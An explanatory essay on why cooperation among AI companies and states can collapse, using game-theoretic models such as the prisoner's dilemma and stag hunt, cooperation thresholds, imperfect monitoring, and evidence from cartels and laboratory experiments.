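# How cooperation among AI companies and states breaks down under political, economic and informational shocks

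## How cooperation holds without an enforcer

Rival companies and rival states sometimes agree to limit how hard they compete. Oil producers agree to pump less, navies to build fewer battleships, and governments to cut emissions. If a court can enforce such a deal, a party that breaks it pays damages, but many of the most important deals have no enforcer. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) argues that states are in this position. No central authority limits how they pursue their interests, and they cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises because they cannot hand ultimate control of their conduct to anyone else.

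An agreement without an enforcer lasts only while it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because it gains more by doing so than by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, gives an exact condition for this. The condition also helps classify the shocks that can end an agreement. A shock is an outside change that alters what the parties know, what they gain or who holds power. A return from cooperation to competition, whether temporary or permanent, is called reversion.

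### The parties and what they could agree on

Cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) involves both companies and states. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the most capable models, called "frontier" models. The most important states are the United States, where these three companies have their headquarters, and China, where their strongest foreign rivals are based. A government could in principle enforce an agreement between two companies in its own country, but nobody can enforce one between the United States and China.

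Possible agreements range from those that require little sacrifice to those that require a lot. Disclosure requires little, and some of it already happens. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, signed an agreement to share three kinds of information. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists them as flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in weapons development or hacking. The forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), named the six members in testimony as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *Progress Update* includes a plan to try the same exchange with AI companies outside the forum. Cooperation probably began with disclosure because a company gives up little competitive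 advantage by warning a competitor about a security hole.

Agreements on testing and pace are harder to reach than bans on specific uses. In September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ranked possible agreements between governments by difficulty. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. He thought joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on models that can develop improved versions of themselves harder still. A speed limit is a form of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

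AI companies and countries can all benefit from slowing development together, but each has an interest in not slowing down alone. Pacing the Frontier (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories wanted the option of slowing down together, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to do so.

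### A single encounter ends in racing

The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two parties each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back or race. The payoffs below are invented for illustration and measured in units of whatever the party cares about. The rival faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Party holds back** | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
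| **Party races** | T = 3.2 | R = 1.0 |

T is the temptation, the payoff from breaking the agreement alone. C is mutual cooperation, R is mutual racing, and S is what a party gets when it restrains itself while the rival advances. (Most textbooks write R for the reward of cooperation and P for the punishment of mutual defection, so their R is C here.)

If the rival holds back, racing yields 3.2 and restraint 2.5. If the rival races, racing yields 1.0 and restraint 0.6. Racing is better either way, so both parties race and get 1.0 each, although both would get 2.5 if they held back. This happens even though neither has misunderstood anything or wished the other harm. Promising beforehand to hold back does not help, because there is no penalty for breaking the promise.

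*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for an AI race in this form, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 in the same order. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task.) The paper argues against this case because it depends on the order of the four payoffs, which is open to dispute.

An AI race could be worse than a prisoner's dilemma. In the laboratory game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 per round, and two who both develop safely earn only 1. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock. Both players prefer the race in any single round, so only the risk of disaster that builds up over the whole game can give them a reason to cooperate. Two players who are always safe expect 59 points in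 total, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. Mutual safety becomes the better outcome once the risk of disaster passes about 13 per cent. Parties who think the risk is lower than that have no dilemma to solve and will not be interested in any scheme for enforcing restraint.

### Repetition and the cooperation threshold

Companies that release a new model every few months interact repeatedly. We can model this as a repeated game in which neither player knows which round will be the last. Each player can base its actions on what the other did in earlier rounds. A player using a trigger strategy cooperates until a specified signal appears, then competes for a set time or forever. Under the harshest version, the grim trigger, a player responds to a single breach by racing permanently.

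Whether the threat works depends on how much the parties care about later periods. The discount factor, written δ, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period, and lies between 0 and 1. It combines impatience with doubt about whether there will be a next period. A company that values next year's profit at 90 per cent of this year's, and sees an 80 per cent chance that the rivalry will still exist by then, has a δ of 0.72.

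Now take a party whose rival plays the grim trigger. If it cooperates in every period, it receives

C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ).

If it breaks the agreement today, it receives T once and R in every later period:

T + δR/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is worth keeping when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR, and solving for δ gives the cooperation threshold:

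**δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)**

With the payoffs above, the lowest δ at which a party does at least as well by keeping the agreement is (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 0.7/2.2, or about 0.318. A party with δ = 0.5 keeps the agreement because it would get 5.0 from keeping it and 4.2 from breaking it. A party with δ = 0.2 would get 3.13 from keeping it and 3.45 from breaking it, so it breaks it.

The grim trigger is the strongest punishment available, so an agreement that fails this test will also fail under any gentler rule. Gentler rules require the parties to be more patient. If the punishment is a single period of racing, after which cooperation resumes, the same payoffs require a δ of at least 0.467. Two periods of punishment lower the requirement to 0.347, close to the threshold under permanent punishment.

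A period here is the time the other side needs to notice a breach and respond. If a party values a payoff one year away at 0.8 of a payoff today, and its rival can respond within six months, δ is about 0.89. If the response takes five years, δ is about 0.33, barely above the threshold, and at six years the agreement fails. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a much richer model, in which two profit-maximising companies choose their speed of development at every moment. When each can hide its progress for a fixed time, lengthening that time lets a cheat build a larger lead before the rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

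The assumption about the last period may not hold for AI. If both parties know which period is last, they will race in it, because neither can be punished afterwards. They then have no reason to hold back in the period before, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier period. Many advocates of racing expect something like a last period, in which the first party to control AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else. A government convinced that this prize is one period away has a δ near zero, however patient it is in general. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would bring such complete domination, and the repeated-game argument for cooperation holds only if they are at least partly right.

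*Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, a 1985 article by Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, names three conditions that affect cooperation: how far the parties' interests overlap, the shadow of the future (how much future payoffs matter to them now), and how many parties there are. The first corresponds to the payoffs and the second to δ. The article also includes reliable information about what others do, and quick feedback when it changes, under the shadow of the future. The two-player formula leaves out the number of parties, but having more of them makes it harder to identify a cheat and to punish one without hurting the others.

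### Fragility

An agreement is fragile when δ is only slightly above the threshold, which is 0.318 in the running example. The larger the margin, the larger the change in payoffs the agreement can withstand. For three values of δ, the table gives the highest temptation and the lowest value of cooperation at which the condition still holds when only that payoff changes.

| δ | Margin | Highest T (now 3.2) | Lowest C (now 2.5) |
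|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.03 | 3.31 | 2.43 |
| 0.50 | 0.18 | 4.00 | 2.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.58 | 16.00 | 1.22 |

At δ = 0.35, a rise of 3 or 4 per cent in the temptation is enough to end cooperation, while at δ = 0.9 the temptation could grow fivefold without ending it. In the absence of a shock, all three agreements look the same from outside because both parties hold back. A record of compliance is therefore weak evidence that an agreement is strong, unless the agreement has already survived a sizeable shock.

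### Why racing always remains possible

Passing the threshold makes cooperation an equilibrium, meaning that neither party gains by departing from it alone, but mutual racing remains an equilibrium too. If a party expects its rival to race in every period whatever happens, its best reply is to do the same, because R exceeds S. This is as true at δ = 0.99 as at δ = 0.35.

The totals over the whole repeated game show this. Here δ is 0.5, and each party chooses between playing the grim trigger and always racing.

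| | Rival plays grim trigger | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| **Party plays grim trigger** | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| **Party always races** | 4.2 | 2.0 |

The game is now a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma, because each party does best by cooperating if the other cooperates and by racing if the other races. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own. Neither hunter is tempted to exploit a partner he knows will cooperate. Cooperation fails only through fear, when a hunter who doubts his partner goes after a hare.

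Some writers think the AI race is a stag hunt even without repetition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner as well as the loser, and that the prize is smaller than advocates of racing suppose. If they are right, racing is worthwhile only for a party that is fairly sure its opponent will race. In the running example, this means that T is lower than C. If T were 2.0 and the other payoffs were unchanged, a party should hold back even in a single encounter if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is at least 0.44.

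*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how two states' choices to race or pause depend on how bad they believe losing control of superintelligent AI would be. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both states consider the catastrophe mild compared with the prize, they race. This region includes the prisoner's dilemma and is largest when the two states are nearly level. If both consider the catastrophe very severe, they pause without needing any assurance. In between is a stag hunt, in which each state prefers a joint pause to a joint race but fears being the only one to stop. In another region, the leader pauses but the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that racing and pacing are both equilibria at intermediate levels of risk, while mutual racing is no longer an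 equilibrium at high risk. In the simple table, this would mean that S is higher than R, because a party would rather fall behind than add to the danger.

Whether AI is better described as a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt therefore matters a little less than the intensity of the debate suggests. Patient parties in a repeated prisoner's dilemma end up in a stag hunt anyway. The main difference is that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma also requires patience, and each side has a reason to watch the other for cheating.

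Cooperation needs less trust when δ is higher. Suppose a party believes that its rival plays the grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always races. In the running example, cooperating is the better choice only if p is at least 0.79 at δ = 0.35, 0.33 at δ = 0.5, and 0.03 at δ = 0.9. A thin margin leaves the agreement exposed to small changes in payoffs and also requires each side to be highly confident that the other will cooperate.

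### What happens in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested this theory on people playing for money. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, covering 2,415 subjects and about 157,000 choices under 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. After each round, a random draw decided whether the match continued, so the experimenters controlled δ directly. Each player saw exactly what the other had done. Most subjects played many matches, usually against different partners, and had time to learn.

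The next table shows the percentage of subjects who cooperated in the opening round of a match. Its last two columns use a stricter test than the threshold. Cooperation passes this test, which game theorists call risk dominance, if it is still the better choice against a partner who is as likely to race throughout as to play the grim trigger. In the running example, that requires a δ of at least 0.423.

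| Match | Threshold not met | Threshold met | Stricter test failed | Stricter test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 34 | 51 | 36 | 54 |
| 7th | 14 | 49 | 16 | 56 |
| 15th | 17 | 53 | 20 | 63 |

Beginners responded only modestly to the incentives. Incentives mattered more with experience, mostly because people stopped cooperating where the threshold was not met. Dal Bó and Fréchette had seen such a decline in an earlier experiment, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, and concluded that meeting the threshold is necessary for cooperation among experienced players. It is not sufficient, since about half of the subjects in the survey who could have sustained cooperation opened by defecting. Where the threshold was met but the stricter test was not, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-off encounters. On this evidence, an agreement with the running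 example's payoffs and a δ between 0.318 and 0.423 would produce little cooperation.

Above the threshold, each extra 0.1 of margin went with roughly 7 percentage points more cooperation in the seventh match and about 10 by the fifteenth. Below the threshold, experienced players showed no such pattern.

The margin does not, however, include S, the payoff from cooperating against a defector. Two of the experiments had the same high δ of 0.875 and thresholds of 0.25 and 0.33, so both had wide margins. In one, subjects lost little by cooperating against a defector, and 86 per cent opened with cooperation in the seventh match. In the other, the loss was about ten times as large relative to the gains from cooperation, and no more than 35 per cent did. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) had already listed a small loss from being exploited among the conditions that make cooperation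 between states more likely, along with the expectation that the other side will cooperate. For an AI agreement, this means that protecting a party that has been cheated may do as much good as punishing the cheat.

In experiments, people largely did use trigger strategies. In the one with payoffs closest to the running example, at δ = 0.75, an estimated 32 per cent of subjects used the grim trigger and 39 per cent used tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Another 14 per cent always defected. Subjects whose previous partner had opened with cooperation were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next match, generally with someone new.

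These results may not fully apply to companies and governments. The subjects knew their payoffs and the value of δ, the average match lasted about three rounds, and nobody risked losing a company or a war. We don't know δ for OpenAI or the Chinese government. The percentages probably won't carry over, but the direction of the effects should, and so should the warning that players may not reach an equilibrium just because it is possible.

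### Three ways back to racing

Three processes can make two parties stop cooperating. They look the same to an observer because both parties end up racing, but they call for different remedies.

Planned punishment is reversion that the agreement prescribes. A party sees the stated signal and races because its trigger strategy requires it to. The condition still holds, and if the punishment has a fixed term, cooperation resumes when the term ends. Such an episode can be a sign that the agreement is working, because a threat that nobody ever carries out soon stops deterring. When signals are noisy, some punishments will fall on parties that did nothing wrong.

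In a collapse, by contrast, the condition for cooperation itself has failed. Suppose δ is 0.35 and the temptation payoff rises from 3.2 to 3.4. The threshold rises to 0.9/2.4, or 0.375, and the parties now do better by breaking the agreement than by keeping it. Waiting and reassurance will not restore cooperation. Someone has to change the payoffs or lengthen the parties' horizon.

Parties can stop expecting each other to cooperate even while the condition for cooperation still holds and nobody has cheated. At δ = 0.35, a party needs to be 79 per cent sure that its rival will cooperate before it will do the same. If a hostile speech or a change of personnel lowers its confidence from 85 to 70 per cent, it races, and the rival's best reply is to race as well, which confirms the fears of both. At δ = 0.5, the same loss of confidence would not have led it to race. The right remedy in this case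 is reassurance rather than more severe penalties.

### Three kinds of shock

The threshold assumed that a breach always comes to light after one period. Let q be the probability that it does, and suppose that a breach which escapes notice has no consequences. The condition then becomes

**T − C ≤ q × δ/(1 − δ) × (C − R)**

The left side is the immediate gain from cheating. The right side is the expected loss, which is the chance of detection, q, multiplied by the weight placed on the future and by the payoff lost in each later period of racing compared with cooperation. When q = 1, this condition is equivalent to the earlier threshold.

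An informational shock changes q, the chance that a breach is detected, or the parties' estimate of it. For example, inspectors may lose access, or a new technique may let a company train a model with less visible hardware. With a discount factor δ of 0.5, the agreement survives if the other side detects at least 47 per cent of breaches, but at δ = 0.35 this threshold rises to 87 per cent.

An economic shock changes T, C or R. For example, a surge of investment in the leading company raises the reward for being ahead alone, and a fall in the perceived danger of AI makes mutual racing look less harmful.

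A political shock changes who holds power, which changes δ, the weight given to future benefits. A government that expects to lose the next election gives less weight to treaty benefits that its opponents will receive. Power can also shift between the parties to an agreement. A rising state that promises restraint today may later gain by breaking its promise, and it has no way to bind itself in advance. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The declining state can foresee this and may prefer to race now, while it still has a chance of winning.

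Real events seldom change only one term. A company that makes a breakthrough and keeps it secret raises its own T and lowers q for everyone else.

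## Informational shocks and the problem of false alarms

The condition for cooperation with q, the chance that a breach comes to light, assumed that a party sees signs of cheating only when its rival has cheated. In practice there are also false alarms, which are signs of cheating when nobody has cheated. When an oil producer's sales fall, a partner may be pumping more than its quota, or a warm winter may have cut demand. An AI company whose models suddenly improve may have broken a limit on training or found a more efficient method within it. Economists call this imperfect monitoring because each party sees only a noisy sign of what the others did. If the parties punish every alarm, they sometimes race for no reason, but if they ignore alarms, any of them can cheat safely.

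### Telling a cheat from bad luck

Economists first worked on this problem in cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, pointed out that a firm that can secretly break the agreement earns more than one that keeps it. The usual method is a hidden discount to a large customer. The other firms see only that some of their customers have left, which also happens for many other reasons.

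Discounts are easier to detect when a firm gives them to more customers. If rivals have a 1 per cent chance of hearing about any one discount, a firm that discounts to 100 customers has a 63 per cent chance of exposure, and with 1,000 customers exposure is nearly certain. Stigler concluded that a cartel can charge many small shops the agreed price while its members undercut each other for the big buyers. Governments that open sealed bids in public are the easiest customers to collude against, because every rival learns the winning price.

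Elsewhere the firms have only circumstantial evidence. In one of Stigler's models, a firm suspects a rival when the firm loses unusually many customers and that rival picks up unusually many of them. Suppose ten sellers share 100 buyers, and in each round 90 per cent of buyers stay with their supplier. A secret price cutter could then raise its sales by 5.4 per cent at each rival's expense, or about 50 per cent in all, without arousing suspicion. If the nine victims pooled their information, the limit would fall to about 29 per cent. The test can also implicate innocent firms, because Stigler estimated that chance alone produces the suspicious pattern about 10 per cent of the time. He did not work out what it costs a cartel to act on such evidence.

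More observations make the evidence clearer. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 but loses 20. If the true loss rate is 30 per cent, a player will lose 20 or more of 50 rounds about one time in twelve, and 40 or more of 100 rounds about one time in fifty. But a cartel that waits for the hundredth round before it responds lets a real cheat keep the profits from the first 99.

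Stigler advised cartels with weak enforcement to set their prices only a little above the competitive level, so that members have little to gain from cheating. He also warned that stories of collapsed cartels give a biased picture, because successful ones are less likely to come to light. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed a wide range of empirical studies and concluded that many cartels survive.

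### Price wars without a cheat

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) asks how a cartel should respond to evidence of this kind. In its model, several firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to produce. The market price depends on total output and on a random demand shock. Every firm sees the price, but none sees the shock or the others' output, so a low price could mean either that demand is weak or that a partner has produced too much.

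The firms agree on each firm's restricted output, a trigger price and how long to compete if the price falls below it. While the price stays at or above the trigger, each firm produces its restricted output. When the price falls below it, all of them switch to the output they would choose in ordinary competition. They keep competing for the agreed period, whatever happens to prices, and then return to restricted output.

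A firm that produces slightly more than its share earns more today. It also lowers the price slightly, which makes the price more likely to fall below the trigger and start a price war, a period of low profits for everyone. In equilibrium the extra profit exactly balances the extra risk, so no firm wants to cheat. Price wars still happen, because weak demand sometimes pushes the price below the trigger even when every firm has kept to its share.

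Green and Porter illustrate this with an industry in which firms check prices weekly and have a 2.5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each week of cooperation. If each alarm leads to a ten-week price war, a war starts about once a year and the firms cooperate 80 per cent of the time.

In the model, recurrent price wars come from a cartel that works as intended. Economists had usually seen such wars as evidence of a cartel that kept failing, and some argued that regulators could leave these industries alone. Even the best agreement for the firms usually restricts output less than a monopolist would, because a smaller restriction weakens the temptation to cheat and allows rarer or shorter price wars.

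Green and Porter acknowledge that the result depends on restrictive assumptions. The industry must be stable, and all firms must see the same signal. Firms must also be unable to punish a single suspect separately, so a price war hurts every firm, including the one that was cheated.

### How much racing a noisy alarm requires

The prisoner's dilemma from the running example shows how signal quality affects the agreement. Let a be the chance of a false alarm in a period when both parties cooperate, and d the chance of an alarm in a period when one cheats. After an alarm, both race for n periods and then cooperate again.

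Let v be what the agreement is worth to a party, at the start of a cooperative period, over and above permanent racing. The current period adds C − R. With probability 1 − a there is no alarm, and the next period begins with v again. With probability a the parties race for n periods, which adds nothing, and v returns only after n + 1 periods. So

v = (C − R) + (1 − a)δv + aδ^(n+1)v.

Writing x for δ − δ^(n+1), the fraction of v that one alarm destroys, this gives

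v = (C − R)/(1 − δ + a·x).

A cheat gains T − C at once and raises the chance of an alarm from a to d. Each alarm costs x·v. Cooperation therefore holds if

**T − C ≤ (d − a)·x·v**

With no false alarms and permanent punishment, this condition reduces to the earlier one, with d in place of q. The table applies it to the running example at δ = 0.9. The last column gives the steady payoff per period worth as much as the agreement.

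| False alarm, a | Alarm after cheating, d | Shortest race that deters, n | Share of time cooperating | Payoff per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 100% | 2.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 2 | 83% | 2.28 |
| 0.10 | 0.3 | 4 | 71% | 2.15 |
| 0.30 | 0.5 | 19 | 15% | 1.45 |
| 0.31 | 0.5 | none is enough | 0% | 1.00 |

False alarms do more damage than missed detections, so a shock that makes innocent behaviour look suspicious can be worse than one that helps cheats hide. Suppose the chance of a false alarm (a) starts at 0.1 and the chance of detecting cheating (d) at 0.5. The gap between them shrinks to 0.2 if either d falls to 0.3 or a rises to 0.3. Four periods of racing are enough to deter cheating in the first case, but the second takes 19, because frequent false alarms also reduce the value of the agreement, and a party with less to lose is harder to deter. If a rises one more percentage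 point, to 0.31, cooperation ends.

False alarms reduce the parties' payoffs however much they care about the future. If the parties could adjust the punishment until it was just severe enough to deter cheating, each would receive C − (T − C)/(d/a − 1) per period, which does not depend on the discount factor δ. The loss shrinks as d/a rises, where d/a is how many times more likely an alarm is after cheating than after compliance. With these payoffs, d/a must be above 1.47 for any cooperation to be possible.

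Noise also means that severe threats reduce the value of an agreement. When parties see each other's actions perfectly, they can threaten to race for ever without reducing that value, because nobody has to carry out the threat. With a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, this threat, known as a grim trigger, ends cooperation for good after ten periods on average, and the agreement is worth only 1.79 per period.

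A safety margin lowers the agreement's payoff for the same reason. Suppose the parties agree on two periods of racing when d is 0.5, and a new way of hiding work then lowers d to 0.3. The expected loss from cheating falls to 0.44, less than the gain of 0.7, so both now want to cheat. If they had agreed on four periods from the start, the agreement would have survived. That margin would have lowered the agreement's payoff per period by about 6 per cent, even if the shock had never come.

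### Why punish an innocent rival?

In Green and Porter's equilibrium, every firm can infer from a low price that demand was weak and that nobody cheated. It seems strange that they then fight a costly price war.

Firms join the price war partly because none can gain by staying out alone, since the best reply to a rival that races is still to race. Green and Porter add that if firms did not respond to low prices, cheating would become profitable in the good periods too. No firm is being punished for its past conduct, but none would have a reason to comply if it did not expect such wars.

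This explains why a party won't call off the race alone, but not why the parties don't call it off together. After an alarm they could meet, agree that it was false and resume cooperation immediately. With a = 0.3 and 19 periods of racing ahead, this would be worth 3.9 to each of them, more than a full period of cooperation is worth. But if both expect to negotiate an end to every punishment, n is in effect zero and cheating carries no penalty, so an agreement that relies on mutual punishment can fail because its members reconcile too easily.

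I do not think the objection is fatal, because the parties can be somewhat lenient when their signals are good. With a = 0.1 and d = 0.5, they could call off up to 23 per cent of the two-period races and still deter cheating, but with a = 0.3 they could call off almost none. Real parties are also less certain of each other's innocence than the firms in the model, which know that everyone is following the equilibrium.

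### Can a better punishment waste less?

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) showed in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* that the best agreement in Green and Porter's model, among those that treat all firms alike, needs only two levels of output and a division of all possible prices into two groups. Making price wars longer when prices are more suspicious would do no better.

Colluding firms' best punishment can be harsher than ordinary competition. *Game Theory and Industrial Organization* (Bagwell and Wolinsky, 2002) explains that firms may flood the market until the price falls low enough to confirm that all of them are taking part, and only then return to collusion. Parties in the running example cannot punish each other this harshly, because each can always secure 1.0 by racing.

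Bagwell and Wolinsky also analyse a simple cartel in which a shared random draw decides whether the firms act on an alarm. Long price wars after a few alarms are as good as short ones after many. In the running example, with a = 0.1 and d = 0.5, racing for two periods after 77 per cent of alarms and racing for ever after 15 per cent of them are both worth 2.33 per period. The theory therefore gives no strong reason to make punishments temporary, although temporary ones do less harm if the parties have misjudged how often false alarms occur.

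False alarms can do still less damage when the signal shows who probably cheated, because the suspect can then compensate the other party and nobody has to race. Bagwell and Wolinsky cite a result by Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin that sufficiently patient parties can get arbitrarily close to full cooperation if the signal identifies the likely cheater well enough. *Collusion Under Monitoring of Sales* applies the idea to cartels whose members see each other's sales but not each other's prices, as in the lysine and vitamin cartels. For a class of such markets, punishments that fall equally on all members cannot sustain any collusion, but it becomes possible when firms that sell more than their quota compensate those that sell less.

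Suppose that an alarm from the bad signal, with a = 0.3 and d = 0.5, now identifies a party. That party pays its rival 3.9 at the start of the next period, which is just enough to deter cheating. Innocent parties pay and receive equally often, so the agreement is worth the full 2.5 per period instead of 1.45. A party will pay because refusal would lead to permanent racing and a loss of 15. Compensation also weakens the renegotiation objection, since the party owed money has no reason to cancel the debt.

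### When each party sees a different signal

Prices are public, so all firms know when a price war has begun. Rival governments that rely on their own intelligence services each see something different. If each of two governments has an independent 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, exactly one will see an alarm in 18 per cent of cooperative periods, and both will in only 1 per cent. If each acts on its own alarms, one will often start racing while the other is still cooperating, which will look to the other like an unprovoked breach.

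A party that thinks this through may not act on its alarm. It believes that its rival complied, and that the rival has probably seen no alarm and will cooperate again. Racing against a cooperating rival is cheating, and the agreement has made cheating worse than complying. But if both parties reason this way, neither responds to alarms, and cheating becomes better than complying because it goes unpunished.

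The parties can try to turn private signals into a public one by sharing what they see or by appointing a joint inspector. Sharing has a weakness that Stigler noticed in cartels, where a firm that contributes information may itself be secretly cutting prices.

People cope with private signals better than this reasoning suggests. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared laboratory games in which subjects had perfect information about past actions, noisy public signals or noisy private signals. Subjects sustained cooperation in all three settings. With noisy signals, they used more complex strategies and were slower to punish.

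### The railroad cartel of the 1880s

The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast. It was legal at the time. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Ellison (2022) described how its members hired a consultant, Albert Fink, to run it. Fink announced the official rate, and low-paid workers counted the grain cars leaving Chicago. The railroads therefore knew how much grain each one carried, but not whether a rival had secretly given a customer a discount.

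In 1983 Robert Porter tested Green and Porter's theory on 328 weeks of the cartel's records, from 1880 to 1886. He found clear evidence that the railroads had switched between cooperation and price war rather than priced in one consistent way. By the estimates Ellison reports, price wars took up about 28 per cent of the weeks. The average rate was 28 cents per hundred pounds during cooperation and 16 cents during price wars. At the start of one war the rate fell from 35 cents to 16 within a week, too fast for a change in costs to explain.

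A cartel that kept collapsing and re-forming would also switch between cooperation and price wars, so switching alone doesn't show that the theory is right. Ellison (1994) therefore examined when the wars began. By the paper's estimates, periods of cooperation lasted about 38 weeks on average and wars about 14. Wars were somewhat more likely to start after one railroad had carried an unusually large share of the grain, or after total traffic had been unexpectedly high. Both are signs that a railroad may have been offering discounts, so the timing of the wars supports the theory.

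But the effect was too weak to deter cheating. A railroad that cut its rates could gain a good deal of traffic while raising the chance of a price war by only a few percentage points. Ellison suggests that Fink may have been too slow to punish, which would have given members reason to cheat, or may have used a better signal that does not appear in the surviving data. The record contains only 8 to 11 price wars, too few to test statistically which explanation is right. Ellison also found suggestive evidence that railroads did secretly cut prices in weeks when demand was suspiciously high.

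The cartel's members knew each other's quantities but not their prices, as in *Collusion Under Monitoring of Sales*. If that paper's result applies to the railroads, price wars that hurt all members equally could not have held the cartel together on their own.

Other causes probably contributed to the price wars. Lobato and Walsh (1994), in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, found that the railroads cut prices in the weeks before the ice melted on the Great Lakes and cheaper shipping returned. Unexpected changes in demand and the entry of new railroads also led to cuts. *The JEC Revisited* attributes the wars to the members' heavy debts, and notes that a cartel of express companies without such debts had no breakdowns in the same period. The railroad record is good evidence that cooperation can return after repeated price wars, but much weaker evidence that the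 wars happened without any cheating.

### Noise in the laboratory

Experimenters can control the noise and see what each player intended. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. Each match had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing after each round. In most sessions the computer sometimes reversed a player's choice. Players knew how often this happened and learned when it had changed their own move, but not when it had changed their partner's.

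The next table shows results from the last four matches of each session, under the payoffs most favourable to cooperation. "Lenient" is the percentage of cases in which a player kept cooperating after the partner's first defection. "Forgiving" is the percentage in which a player who had begun to punish resumed cooperating.

| Chance of a reversed move | Cooperation, all rounds | Lenient | Forgiving |
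|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | 42 | 19 |
| 1/16 | 82 | 77 | 47 |
| 1/8 | 59 | 66 | 32 |

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* found that a low error rate did not reduce cooperation, apparently because players became more tolerant. Many wrote afterwards that they had treated a first defection as a mistake. At the higher error rate, cooperation fell by about a quarter. It also depended on the payoffs. At that error rate, players cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds when the payoffs made cooperation impossible to sustain in equilibrium, compared with 49 to 61 per cent under the other payoffs. FORRT's database of replications lists one successful repeat of the study, from 2016.

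Waiting for a second alarm makes the evidence much stronger. If the probability of a false alarm is a = 0.1 and the probability of detecting cheating is d = 0.5, two alarms in a row have a 1 per cent chance if both parties comply and a 25 per cent chance if one cheats both times. Two alarms are therefore 25 times as likely under cheating as under compliance, compared with 5 times for a single alarm. This leniency works well against persistent cheating but badly against occasional cheating, because a party that cheats once, after a quiet period, and then complies has only a 5 per cent chance of setting off two alarms in a row.

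Fudenberg and colleagues found the same weakness in one of the most popular strategies, which punishes only after two defections in a row. A player can exploit it by alternating between defection and cooperation. Few of their subjects seem to have done so, and lenient strategies earned good payoffs against the other subjects. A company or government with years to study its rival's rules would be more likely to discover this weakness.

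The experiment's signals were also fairly clear. Even at the higher error rate, a partner who meant to defect was seven times as likely to be seen defecting as one who meant to cooperate. In the calculations above, cooperation became fragile when this ratio was about 1.7, and the experiment did not test signals that poor.

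## Economic shocks that make breaking an agreement pay

Cooperation can break down when the payoffs change, even if the parties see each other's conduct perfectly. In a boom, a party may gain more this year by breaking an agreement than the other side could ever take back by racing. A party running out of money may not care much what happens next year. Economists have studied both situations mostly in cartels, whose payoffs are profits and whose conduct is often well documented in prosecutors' files.

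### A boom that everyone can see

*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984) models how a cartel behaves when demand fluctuates and every firm sees current demand before setting its price. In the basic model, firms make the same product at the same constant cost per unit. A firm that slightly undercuts the agreed price takes the whole market for one period, after which every firm sells at cost forever. Demand in one period does not help predict demand in the next.

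If N firms each earn a profit of Π by keeping the agreement, a firm that cheats earns almost NΠ, a gain of almost (N − 1)Π. This gain rises with demand. The punishment is the loss of the cartel's future profits, which depends on average demand in later periods, so it is the same in a boom as in a slump. Once demand passes a certain level, the gain exceeds the punishment and undercutting the monopoly price becomes profitable.

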